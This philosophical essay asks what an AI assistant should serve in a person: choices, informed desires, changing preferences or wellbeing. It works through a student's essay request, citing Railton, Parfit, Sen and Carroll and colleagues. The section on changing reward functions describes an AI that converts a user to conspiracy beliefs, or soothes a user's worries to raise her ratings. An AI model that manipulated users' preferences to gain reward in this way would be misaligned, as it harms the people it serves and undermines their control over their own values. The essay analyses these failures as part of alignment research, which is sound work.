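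Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Yet users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, which is a slight difference (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). They rated its *political* tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. So what users did differed from what they said they wanted mainly for political tweets, and the two roughly matched for tweets in general.

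Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by each user's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted removed some of what upset them, but it may also have confirmed what they already believed. The study covered one site at one time, and its users were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The tweets available for re-ranking also included few civil ones from the other side, so the study can't show whether users would have welcomed them.

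A chat assistant that learned from the length of conversations would face the same difficulty. The student might talk to it until two in the morning because it was helping her, or because it kept suggesting one more revision.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

The smoker and the Twitter user act differently from what they say, which reveals the problem. But even when a person's words and actions agree, there can still be reason to doubt that they show what the person wants. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. It would say that it doesn't want them, and it walks away. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe *adaptive preferences*, which people form when they stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason.

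Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply this idea to poverty and to the position of women. People who have had little all their lives may learn to expect little, and a wife may accept a smaller share of the household's food or money as normal. Their contentment is poor evidence that they have enough. A student from a school that never sends anyone to university may likewise sincerely tell an assistant that she only wants help with a job application.

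*Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, objects that this way of thinking leads toward a dangerous form of paternalism. If an outsider can dismiss a person's choices as the result of oppression, he can dismiss almost any choice he dislikes. The objection has force because adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Elster distinguished the fox from people who deliberately adjust their aims to what is possible. Someone who gives up running after an injury and takes up chess may be right to say that she no longer misses running. An assistant that has only the student's messages can't tell whether she has accepted a limit or has never been allowed to question it, but it can mention the scholarship and see whether she is interested.

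### The case for relying on choices anyway

The best argument for deferring to a person's choices is that they constrain the assistant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes economists who treat odd choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. These economists assume a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, an idea the paper questions on both psychological and philosophical grounds. If no such inner agent exists, someone who claims to speak for her may be giving his own opinion.

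Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem adds to this worry. An assistant that is free to suppose any bias in the student can attribute any goal to her, including one that justifies what it already planned to do. It has much less freedom in reporting what she chose. She took finished text nine times out of ten, and if the assistant reports something else, she or anyone with the logs can show that it is wrong. Her choices are therefore a useful check on the assistant's theories about her, even though they can't show which theory is true.

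The check is weaker when the assistant controls the options. If it stops offering coaching because she seldom takes it, its logs will soon show that she always chooses finished text. The essays she wrote before she had an assistant are better evidence in this respect, because no assistant selected the stories she chose from.

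## Would a better-informed or later self be a better guide?

The student's record reflects only what she knew when she made it. She has never defended an essay in front of an interviewer, so her earlier essays and her nine choices of finished text can't show what she would want if she had. Many philosophers hold that a person's good depends on what she would want if gaps like this were filled. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) explains the appeal of this view with two examples. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. Someone else would love pineapple but doesn't know it. In both cases, what the person wants differs from what would benefit them because they lack information.

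### Wants that survive the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for deciding which desires to trust. In what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it wouldn't. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper considers a twenty-year-old who wants to start smoking. She knows that at sixty she will be in great fear of dying from lung cancer, but sixty seems too far away to worry about. If dwelling on that future fear would extinguish her desire to smoke, the desire is irrational by Brandt's test.

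The student might hear about the interview and still want the finished essay, but change her mind after spending an hour imagining the questions. She can change her mind without learning anything new, so the test requires more than telling people the facts.

Brandt's test gives an odd result for stubborn cravings. He counted a desire as irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it", so a smoker's craving passes if no amount of reflection would weaken it, even if she hates the craving. Piper also doubts that the word "actually" adds much, because nobody has put the smoker through the procedure and the claim is still about an imagined situation. An assistant that relied on the test would have to predict the result for each user.

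### The ideal adviser

Full information can also remove wants that a person ought to keep. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to see a film and so has good reason to look up the showing times. A fully informed version of her would already know the times, so she would not want to look them up.

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) avoids this problem by having the informed self give advice. Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of herself and her surroundings, and no errors in reasoning about means and ends. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, not what A+ wants for herself. A+ would want the filmgoer to look up the times.

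Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even knowing how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Another traveler, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and Railton attributes the difference to how well each man's wants matched his interests.

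On this view, the facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make the liquids good for him, not Lonnie-Plus's recommendation. Those facts also explain the recommendation. An assistant therefore doesn't need an all-knowing copy of a person to advise her well. It could help Lonnie with ordinary medical knowledge, and recommend an outline to the student because it knows about the interview and what she hopes to get from the scholarship.

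Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed something similar as a goal for a very powerful AI. He called it *extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". He meant it for humanity as a whole, but in a comment under the LessWrong post, he applied it to one person, who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water. An accurate model of her behavior predicts that she will drink the bleach. If the AI can separate her values from her beliefs, it can replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, run the model again and find that she wants water. Yudkowsky expects the separation to be difficult because human decisions are messy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that her behavior alone can't determine it.

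### Wants about wants

Some people know all the relevant facts and still want to change what they want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this using orders of desire. A desire to smoke is first-order, and a desire to be rid of it is second-order. Frankfurt uses the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast two of his examples. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and she wants to act on the desire to abstain. The wanton addict has the same conflict but no preference about which desire she acts on.

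The smoker who wishes to quit resembles the unwilling addict, so an assistant could use Frankfurt's distinction to favor her wish to quit over her craving. But a second-order desire is still a desire, and she might have a third-order desire that opposes it, such as a wish that she cared less about her health. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt considered in later articles which of these higher-order elements a person identifies with wholeheartedly.

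The philosopher Gary Watson avoided the ladder of desires by distinguishing wanting from valuing. A squash player who has just lost may want to hit his opponent with his racket but not value doing so, because he sees nothing good in it. For Watson, people act unfreely when their own motivation prevents them from doing what they value. On this account, the smoker's wish to quit has authority because it expresses her judgment about how to live, which a craving does not.

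Both approaches let the person correct her own wants. The student can tell an assistant that she wishes she didn't keep taking finished text, so it doesn't have to imagine an ideal version of her. But neither approach would help Lonnie, who may be entirely happy with his craving for milk. Values can also depend on false beliefs. If the student values writing because she wrongly imagines that writers work alone and undisturbed, she may still need the facts.

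### Can one self compare every life?

Lonnie's adviser needs to know about digestion, but if the student asks whether to become a writer or a chemist, her adviser needs to know what both lives would be like for her. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach is unworkable, and the LessWrong post sets out his objections.

Two of them start from the claim that people can judge some lives only by living them. Living one life may also leave a person unable to judge another fairly, so the adviser would have to live as a writer, forget it, live as a chemist, forget that too, and finally recover all her memories. But suddenly remembering a life, along with many others, may be very unlike having lived it. Someone who recalls a hundred careers may no longer grasp how much a first publication meant to a writer who had known only one. Sobel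 also worries that the process could drive the adviser insane. Assuming that she stays sane doesn't help if anyone similar enough to speak for the student would go mad.

Another objection is that the student has many possible advisers, since an idealized version of her at eighteen may give different advice from one at forty. Finally, an adviser used to near-perfection might see the student's ordinary life the way we might see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

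The philosopher Connie Rosati raises a related difficulty, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life normally requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that imagining such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible.

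Rosati's other argument is that a person may not care what her adviser wants for her. The adviser may need empathy to understand how much a blunt person hurts her friends, but if the blunt person has none, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Rosati also argues that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and so neglect their ideals about what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that ideals can be among a person's motivations. An empathetic adviser can appeal to a blunt person's wish to be kinder, but Rosati's argument still applies if she has no such wish.

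L. A. Paul's work on *transformative experience* shows why more information may not be enough. Becoming a parent, for example, teaches people something they couldn't have learned any other way, so a woman can't fully judge beforehand what parenthood would be like for her. Afterwards she can, but she may be judging it with preferences that parenthood gave her. An adviser could know everything about her earlier and later preferences and still not know which to use. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

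Defenders of the ideal adviser can replace the single all-knowing self with a group. In one model from the LessWrong post, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, many versions of a person are simulated from different starting times and along different paths, and they vote and trade as a parliament. No version has to live every life, and voting lets versions that disagree reach a decision. The co-authors admit that no member could compare all the lives, that a parliament chosen at random might contain many insane members, and that the members may still look down on ordinary lives. They answer that the parliament is a method of finding out what is good for a person, so it only has to be right often enough to be useful, while a theory of what that good is would have to be right in every case.

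Norlin suggests a more modest change, limiting the adviser to what the actual person is capable of knowing. This is enough for most of what people ask an assistant. The student has never been through a scholarship interview, but many others have, and she can learn from them what it is like without becoming a different person. Norlin's change helps much less with a question like whether to have a child.

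### The same facts in different words

One objection to Brandt's test, from the philosopher David Velleman, is that a fact can affect people differently depending on whether they encounter it in words, pictures or metaphors, and that asking for vividness doesn't single out one correct form. An assistant could tell the student that the committee may ask about her essay, or it could describe her sitting in silence while three strangers wait for an answer. Both might be accurate, but the second seems more likely to make her choose the outline. If her informed preference is whatever she would want after taking in the facts, the assistant can change that preference by how it words them.

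A defender could count only the wants that persist however the facts are presented. That would probably settle Lonnie's case, because no honest description makes milk a good treatment for dehydration. But if a person's wants vary with the description, she would have no informed preference for the assistant to follow. Railton mentions a similar problem, that giving someone the information needed to find out her interests may disturb her psychology and change those interests. He hopes that many small, definite changes in belief could add up to the fully informed self if their order made no difference, which he calls "a big 'if'".

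Information also may not change what a person ultimately wants. David Hume held that someone can choose total ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort without making a mistake in reasoning. Railton accepts that some people may by nature need unappetizing things to flourish. He would criticize cruel desires as immoral while allowing that satisfying them might be good for the person who has them. Anyone who thinks self-destruction is bad for people whatever they would want needs a theory of wellbeing that doesn't rest on wants.

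Michael Smith now thinks his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* gave the wrong answer to the question of whether reasoning can criticize desires for things wanted for their own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent. The definition of an ideal self is also open. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists several kinds of idealization, including full access to information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases, and negotiation between different perspectives. An assistant that claims to speak for a person's better self has to choose among these or let the person choose.

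### Wants that change over time

Real people change too, and an assistant may help to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The student is in a similar position if she told her assistant last month to withhold finished text and asks for some tonight. Carroll and colleagues also consider an assistant trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It might learn to soothe her worries about her health, since that is easier than getting her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

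The usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions contains states of the world, *s*, actions, *a*, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, meaning anything in her mind that affects how she judges what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs or emotions. Her reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), which can differ with θ even if the same action leads from the same situation, s, to the same result, s′. Another function gives the probability of what comes next:

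T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This formula includes both the new situation and the new cognitive state θ′, so an action can change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it.

In one of their examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives doing nothing a reward of 10 and seeing the theories −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who gives seeing more of them 100 and doing nothing −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing the theories earns 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step would therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

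Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgment counts | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | converts him, given at least three steps |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | converts him, even in one step |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | leaves him alone, unless he started as a believer |
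| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how his views develop | leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob at the current step, ignoring later ones | leaves him alone, unless he is already a believer |
| Privileged reward | whichever version of Bob the designer chooses | depends on that choice |
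| ParetoUD | every version of himself Bob could become | leaves him alone |

Judging the system by what the final Bob wants gives it the most freedom to manipulate him, because the earlier Bob's objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard RLHF, in which people judge answers after reading them. Judging by what the initial Bob wants seems safer, but if he starts as a believer, the system has to keep him a believer even if he later changes his mind, which they call *reward lock-in*.

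Several notions that protect Bob do not protect Derek, a character in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he is not pursuing it. If the assistant encourages him to become one, he will hate the life and rate every further step at −10. A system that follows his initial judgment pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. So does one that uses natural shifts, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. A myopic system does the same because it ignores his later unhappiness. Such a system may also show people clickbait, which pleases them now but makes them distrust later recommendations.

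A rule against any influence on how a person's wants develop would protect both men, but it would also rule out much of what people want from a tutor or therapist. If the assistant taught the student to write, she might start to enjoy drafting and stop asking for finished text, and the rule forbids that kind of influence.

Deferring to one privileged version of a person resembles following an ideal adviser or Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find the right version in practice, because designers would have to remove every bias from what a person says and does, or put her into an ideal state of mind that nobody can reach. Serving even the right version can turn the person into someone else, as Derek's ambition turns him into a poet who hates poetry.

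*ParetoUD* allows influence only when every version of the person would find the system's behavior at least as good as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the total reward that the version with cognitive state θ expects, π is the system's way of behaving, and π_noop is doing nothing. Among the behaviors that pass, the system picks one where no alternative would make one version better off without making another worse off. The natural Bob vetoes conspiracy theories, so only doing nothing passes. This rule is very cautious, and it requires a clear definition of doing nothing. If the student has asked for an essay due at midnight and the assistant doesn't respond, she may lose the scholarship.

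Bob's numbers are invented, and a critic might say that the natural Bob should give his own conversion a far worse score than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own scores, and the escalation would never end. Adding up rewards over time also assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale, which philosophers dispute. The examples are too simple to show how often real assistants influence people badly, but one failure is enough to show that a notion isn't a safe rule for every case.

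### Which changes are legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues describe another person, Diana, with the same numbers they use for Bob. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. A formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so the difference must lie in something the model leaves out.

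Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, judges a change by how it comes about. She considers it illegitimate to the extent that it undermines the person's ability to direct and correct the process. If Diana hired the trainer knowing that she would resist it when tired, the nudges are part of her own plan, and she can cancel the service. Bob didn't ask for conspiracy theories, and believing them may make him less able to question them. Diana's case would look more like Bob's if the trainer hid how it worked or made itself hard to turn off.

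The model can't directly represent Diana's wish for the trainer to change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another, which would add something like Frankfurt's second-order desires. It would still be unclear whether to rely on her approval before a change or after it. Approval afterwards may result from the influence, as with Alice, who ends up satisfied. Relying on prior approval avoids this problem, but a person can't fully assess a transformative experience in advance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that once preferences change or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what aligning an assistant with them means. The paper proposes aligning it with the standards of a good assistant instead.

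The student's instruction from last month has some advantages over tonight's request. She gave it in a calm moment because she expected to be tempted, and the assistant didn't talk her into it. But she may not have known then about the scholarship, or that she would have only a few hours to write the essay.

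## What makes a person's life go well, and must they want it?

Some philosophers hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they would ever want them. If so, the student could have been wrong about what is good for her both when she gave last month's instruction and when she made tonight's request. An assistant might not be able to work out what is good for her from the wishes of any version of her.

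The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes *wellbeing* as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good as a means to something else. Scholarship money, for instance, is good for a student only because of what she can do with it. The entry also distinguishes which things are good for someone from what makes them good. Two philosophers may agree that an evening of writing was good for the student, but one may think so because she enjoyed it and the other because she wanted it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of what makes them good into three kinds, based on pleasure, on getting what one wants, or on a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

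### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, starts from the idea that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects what her experiences are like. If fame could benefit a painter without affecting his experiences, it should also be able to benefit him after his death. But Vincent van Gogh longed for recognition and became enormously famous only after he died, and his life still seems to have been unfortunate. So fame that a painter never experiences does him no good.

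One of Parfit's cases suggests the opposite. A father tries to give his children a good start but makes serious mistakes, and he dies before their lives go wrong as a result. He has failed at one of the things he cared about most. Many people would say that this failure made his life go worse, although he never found out about it.

Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) poses the best-known objection to hedonism. It describes a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just feel as if we did. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. The student faces a similar choice on a small scale. If she submits finished text, she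 will have an essay without having written it, and that matters only if there is more to a good life than how it feels.

Hedonists reply that our reluctance to plug in is poor evidence against their view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of the students whom the philosopher Dan Weijers surveyed in 2014 would not plug in. But a third of those who refused seemed to ignore the rules of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had enjoyed most of her best experiences there, 55% chose the machine for her. People may therefore refuse partly because they prefer the life they already have. Still, close to half did not choose the machine even for the stranger, so the survey weakens Nozick's objection without removing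 it.

Bramble doubts that the machine could supply the full pleasures of love, because people who only pretend to love us get small things wrong. According to the encyclopedia, this objection also breaks the rules of the thought experiment, since Nozick's machine works perfectly. Bramble then imagines a machine that would give you exactly the experiences you would have had outside it, and sees no loss in plugging in, though anyone who wants their friends to be real will disagree.

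An assistant that served the student's pleasure would finish the essay quickly and let her sleep, unless it expected a miserable interview to outweigh her relief. It would also praise her writing, and whether the praise was true would matter only if she might find out. It would not treat her report of how she felt as final. Bramble argues that people often misjudge their feelings, as when a tense person notices the tension only during a massage.

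### Getting what one wants

A desire theory handles the experience machine more easily, because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by floating in a tank. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, adds that it is hard to believe we can benefit a person by giving her something she will never care about. And since nearly everyone wants knowledge and friends, the theory can explain why these look like goods for everyone. If someone had no interest in friendship, it is at least doubtful that friends would benefit her.

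People want many things that have little to do with their own lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. If getting what we want is always good for us, the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. One remedy is to count only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, since a fan may want her team to win as much as she wants anything for herself. Another remedy is to count a fulfilled desire only if the person learns that it has been fulfilled, so Parfit benefits only if he hears of the recovery. But this implies that a spouse's affair does a person no harm if they never find out.

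Unwelcome desires cause a different problem. In another of Parfit's cases, someone offers to addict you to a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and to supply it for life. You would wake each morning with an intense desire for it and satisfy that desire at once. Suppose satisfying the desire counts as +10 each day, and your frustrated wish to be free of the addiction counts as −3. On a theory that adds up desires, the addiction then improves your life by 7 points a day. Ignoring every desire a person would rather not have doesn't solve this, because someone in severe pain would rather not have the desire for it to stop, but the pain is still bad for her.

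Parfit finds it more plausible to count only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. On this view, the addiction is bad for you because you would prefer a life without the drug. Heathwood points out that some people never form such preferences, and suggests distinguishing what truly appeals to a person from what she is merely disposed to go after. The addict is disposed to take the daily dose, but it doesn't appeal to her. The student could have chosen finished text nine times because it appealed or out of habit.

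In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent person whose one aim is to count blades of grass on well-trimmed lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could make great progress in mathematics instead and still prefers to count. More information won't change his mind, so a desire theory implies that counting grass is best for him. Rawls accepted this. Heathwood notes that defenders can accept such conclusions and still criticize a desire on moral or aesthetic grounds. This defense is harder to make for another man Parfit describes, who knows the alternatives and still wants above all to cause as much pain as he can without getting caught.

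Desires that rest on ignorance are less of a problem than they seem for a theory of well-being that counts only a person's actual desires. Heathwood imagines someone who craves a slice of cherry pie without knowing about their new allergy to cherries. An ideal adviser could correct the craving, but Heathwood offers a simpler solution. Eating the pie would satisfy one desire and frustrate many others, such as the desire not to feel sick, so the theory can still imply that the person should not eat it.

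The student wants the finished essay tonight, but getting it may frustrate her desire to do well in front of the committee. An assistant serving her desires would weigh all of them, including those she will have next month, and might well send the outline instead.

### Good for her whether or not she wants it

Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. His list of bads includes being deceived and losing one's liberty. The legal philosopher John Finnis names seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Finnis holds that none of these is just a means to another, and that no common scale measures them all.

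The main argument for an objective list theory is that its order of explanation is closer to how most of us think when we decide what to want. A desire theorist says that deception is bad for people because they don't want it, while an objective list theorist says that people don't want it because it is bad for them. The student wants to write because she thinks writing is worthwhile, not the other way around.

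Critics reply that such a list can alienate a person from her own good. Railton, who proposed the ideal adviser, called it "intolerably alienated" to think that something could be good for a person if it would not engage her even when she was rational and aware. It does seem strange to tell the grass-counter that mathematics would make his life better if it would always bore him.

Bramble rejects Railton's requirement and describes Testy Tom, a grumpy man in 1964 who despises the Beatles. Tom's wife plays their records anyway, and he is horrified to find himself tapping his toes. His enjoyment seems good for him in one respect, although he wants no part of it. This is a fair counterexample, and it shows that a person can benefit from something she doesn't want. But since Tom does enjoy the music, it doesn't show that she can benefit from something that gives her nothing.

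Parfit describes a compromise on which what is good for people may be to have knowledge, love or beauty in their lives while strongly wanting them, with either part having little or no value without the other. This works roughly like multiplying an activity's worth by the person's enthusiasm for it, so if either is zero, the product is zero. Hedonists notice that knowledge without any enjoyment seems worthless and infer that the enjoyment supplied all the value, but that inference assumes the values of the two parts are added together.

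A list can also include autonomy, which would make it good for the student to run her own life. Paternalism is a separate question, because even someone who is sure what belongs on the list may have no right to impose it on her.

An assistant working from Parfit's list would ask the student to write a draft and would then comment on it, because that develops her abilities. On the compromise view, it would do this only if she could come to care about the work.

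### Needs

A list looks less like one person's taste if people suffer harm when they lack the things on it. The philosopher David Wiggins used this idea to explain how needs differ from wants. Whether a person wants something depends on how she thinks of it, but whether she needs it depends on how the world is. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler, wanted milk but needed clear liquids. In Wiggins's strictest sense, a person needs something if she will be harmed without it in every realistic and acceptable way things could go.

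Harry Frankfurt observed that many needs depend on wants. The student needs a working laptop because she wants to submit an essay tonight, and if she gave up that plan she would no longer need the laptop, though she would still need sleep. Frankfurt thought that needs like sleep, which don't depend on what a person wants, have a stronger claim on other people's help than mere desires do. But to say what a person needs, one has to know what harms her, and philosophers who disagree about wellbeing also disagree about harm. The grass-counter needs mathematics only if a life without it is worse. The idea of need works best for things like sleep, food and safety, whose absence is bad on almost any theory, and an assistant that served the student's needs would put her sleep before her essay.

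Psychologists have tried to establish through research what people need. Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that everyone has three psychological needs. *Autonomy* here means acting willingly, so a person who gladly follows advice can have it. *Competence* means feeling effective at what one does, and *relatedness* means feeling close to other people. According to the theory, people do worse without these things even if they don't value them.

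Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues tested that last claim in 2015 with questionnaires in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, people who felt more autonomous, competent and connected also reported greater wellbeing. The link was just as strong among people who said they wanted these things less, which counts against the idea that they are good only for people who want them. But people rated themselves, and someone in a good mood may rate everything more highly. Experiments support parts of the theory more directly. In many of them, paying people for an interesting task made them less likely to continue it in their free time, although psychologists dispute how general the effect is. Neither kind of study follows people over their whole lives, and both measure wellbeing in ways that a hedonist or a list theorist could reject.

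An assistant guided by this theory would let the student choose how to work, give her a task she could manage at that hour, and perhaps suggest that a friend read the result.

### Her own verdict on her life

L. W. Sumner and Valerie Tiberius try to define wellbeing from the person's own point of view without counting every desire she has. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner argues that wellbeing is *authentic happiness*. A person is happy if she feels satisfied with her life and judges that it is going well, and her happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. A man whose family secretly despises him may be satisfied with his life, but if learning the truth would change his verdict, his satisfaction doesn't show that his life is going well. Contentment that rests on adaptive preferences doesn't show this either.

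Everyone's standards come from somewhere, so the demand for autonomy is open to the same charge of paternalism as the idea of adaptive preferences. Sumner answers that we should take people at their word unless there is a particular reason for doubt. Some philosophers also object that being satisfied with one's life is hardly different from thinking it meets one's desires for it as a whole, which would make Sumner's view a version of Parfit's global theory. An assistant serving the student's authentic happiness would tell her about the interview and then accept her judgment about which kind of help suits her life.

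Tiberius argues in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) that a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfills values that suit her. Suitable values fit her emotions and desires as well as her judgments, and she can pursue them together over time. Others can therefore question one of her values by appealing to her own attitudes. If the student hated every hour she spent writing, her ambition to be a writer would suit her badly, however sincerely she held it. Like any theory that rests on a person's attitudes, this one has trouble with the grass-counter, whose values may fit him perfectly. Tiberius can reply that few real people are like him, since most of us have emotional ties and interests that such a life would neglect. An assistant serving the student's values would try to honor several of them at once, perhaps by having her write the opening while it trimmed the rest.

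### What she is able to do and be

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum turn from what a person has or feels to what she is able to do and be, which they call her *capabilities*. Two people with the same possessions may have very different capabilities. A library book is of no use to someone who can't read, and a house with stairs may not be safe for someone with weak legs. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build on Sen's notation for this in order to define when an AI system really helps someone:

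b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for the person's resources, c for her characteristics, such as skills and health, and s for the society she lives in. The function f is the way she uses what she has, and b is the resulting set of things she does and is. Her freedom is the collection of every b she could achieve. For the student, x includes the laptop and the assistant, c includes her skill and her tiredness, and s includes the committee's rules. Finished text adds to x, while coaching can change c, because practice builds a skill she keeps after she closes the laptop.

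London and Heidari then judge her freedom in two ways. The first is whether she can reach a minimum to which everyone is entitled. They take its contents from Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. People must be *able* to reach this minimum, but they needn't choose to. Someone who works long hours because she loves her job is in a different position from someone who can't afford to stop. Similarly, the student can stay up all night without falling below the minimum if she could have slept.

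London and Heidari treat the minimum as something others owe a person, and don't claim that a freedom she never uses makes her life go better. They judge how well her life goes by a second standard, her own *life plan*, which consists of her well-informed and considered values. They distinguish these values from passing preferences, which are fine for choosing a pencil but not for momentous decisions.

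The life plan gives each option a separate score for each goal and doesn't add the scores up. Suppose the student wants to win the scholarship and to become a writer, and that finished text scores (8, 1) on these goals, an outline (6, 5) and a blank page (3, 5). The outline is better than the blank page because it scores higher on the first goal and the same on the second. Finished text scores higher than the outline on the first goal but lower on the second, so the theory ranks neither above the other and leaves the choice to her.

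A system benefits her *weakly* if it lets her do something new, however trivial, like a speaker that plays music on command. It benefits her *meaningfully* if it raises her basic capabilities or improves the best options in her life plan. Offering the outline to a student with a blank page benefits her meaningfully. Finished text does not meet London and Heidari's formula for meaningful benefit, because it serves one goal at the expense of the other, although they also write that a new way of carrying out a life plan counts. The test for harm is stricter. An interaction wrongs her if it removes one of her best options and leaves nothing at least as good by her own values. Once she has both kinds of help, a developer who withdrew finished text for her own good would wrong her, because nothing left would match its score of 8.

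Assistance fails, on this account, when someone else's goals replace those of the person being helped. In *deception*, the other party controls what she knows, and in *coercion*, he threatens to make her worse off. In *exploitation*, he steers her toward his own gain or a third party's, and in *paternalism*, toward what he thinks is good for her. *Domination* is the general case, in which she does what he wants regardless of her values. In one of London and Heidari's examples, a relative who puts safety first installs a monitoring device in the home of an older woman who would rather have her privacy. They excuse such interference only if the helper knows what she would choose given her values, she lacks a relevant fact, he has no way to tell her, and the burden on her is proportionate.

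Applying this model requires knowing the student's life plan, but London and Heidari expect helpers to misjudge other people's values often. They also treat those values as fixed, so the model doesn't cover whether an assistant may change them. They intend the model to guide designers and don't mean for anyone to automate it. An assistant that followed it would offer the student both the outline and the finished text, explain how each would affect her two goals, and let her choose.

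### Where the choice of theory changes the advice

For most requests, an assistant doesn't have to pick a theory. A humiliating interview would be unpleasant, frustrate the student's desires and hurt her chances of studying, so every account gives the assistant a reason to mention it. Sleep, friends and useful skills are also good for her on every account, though for different reasons. The accounts differ when something is good for her on one of them but she neither wants nor enjoys it, or when she is content with something that others consider worthless.

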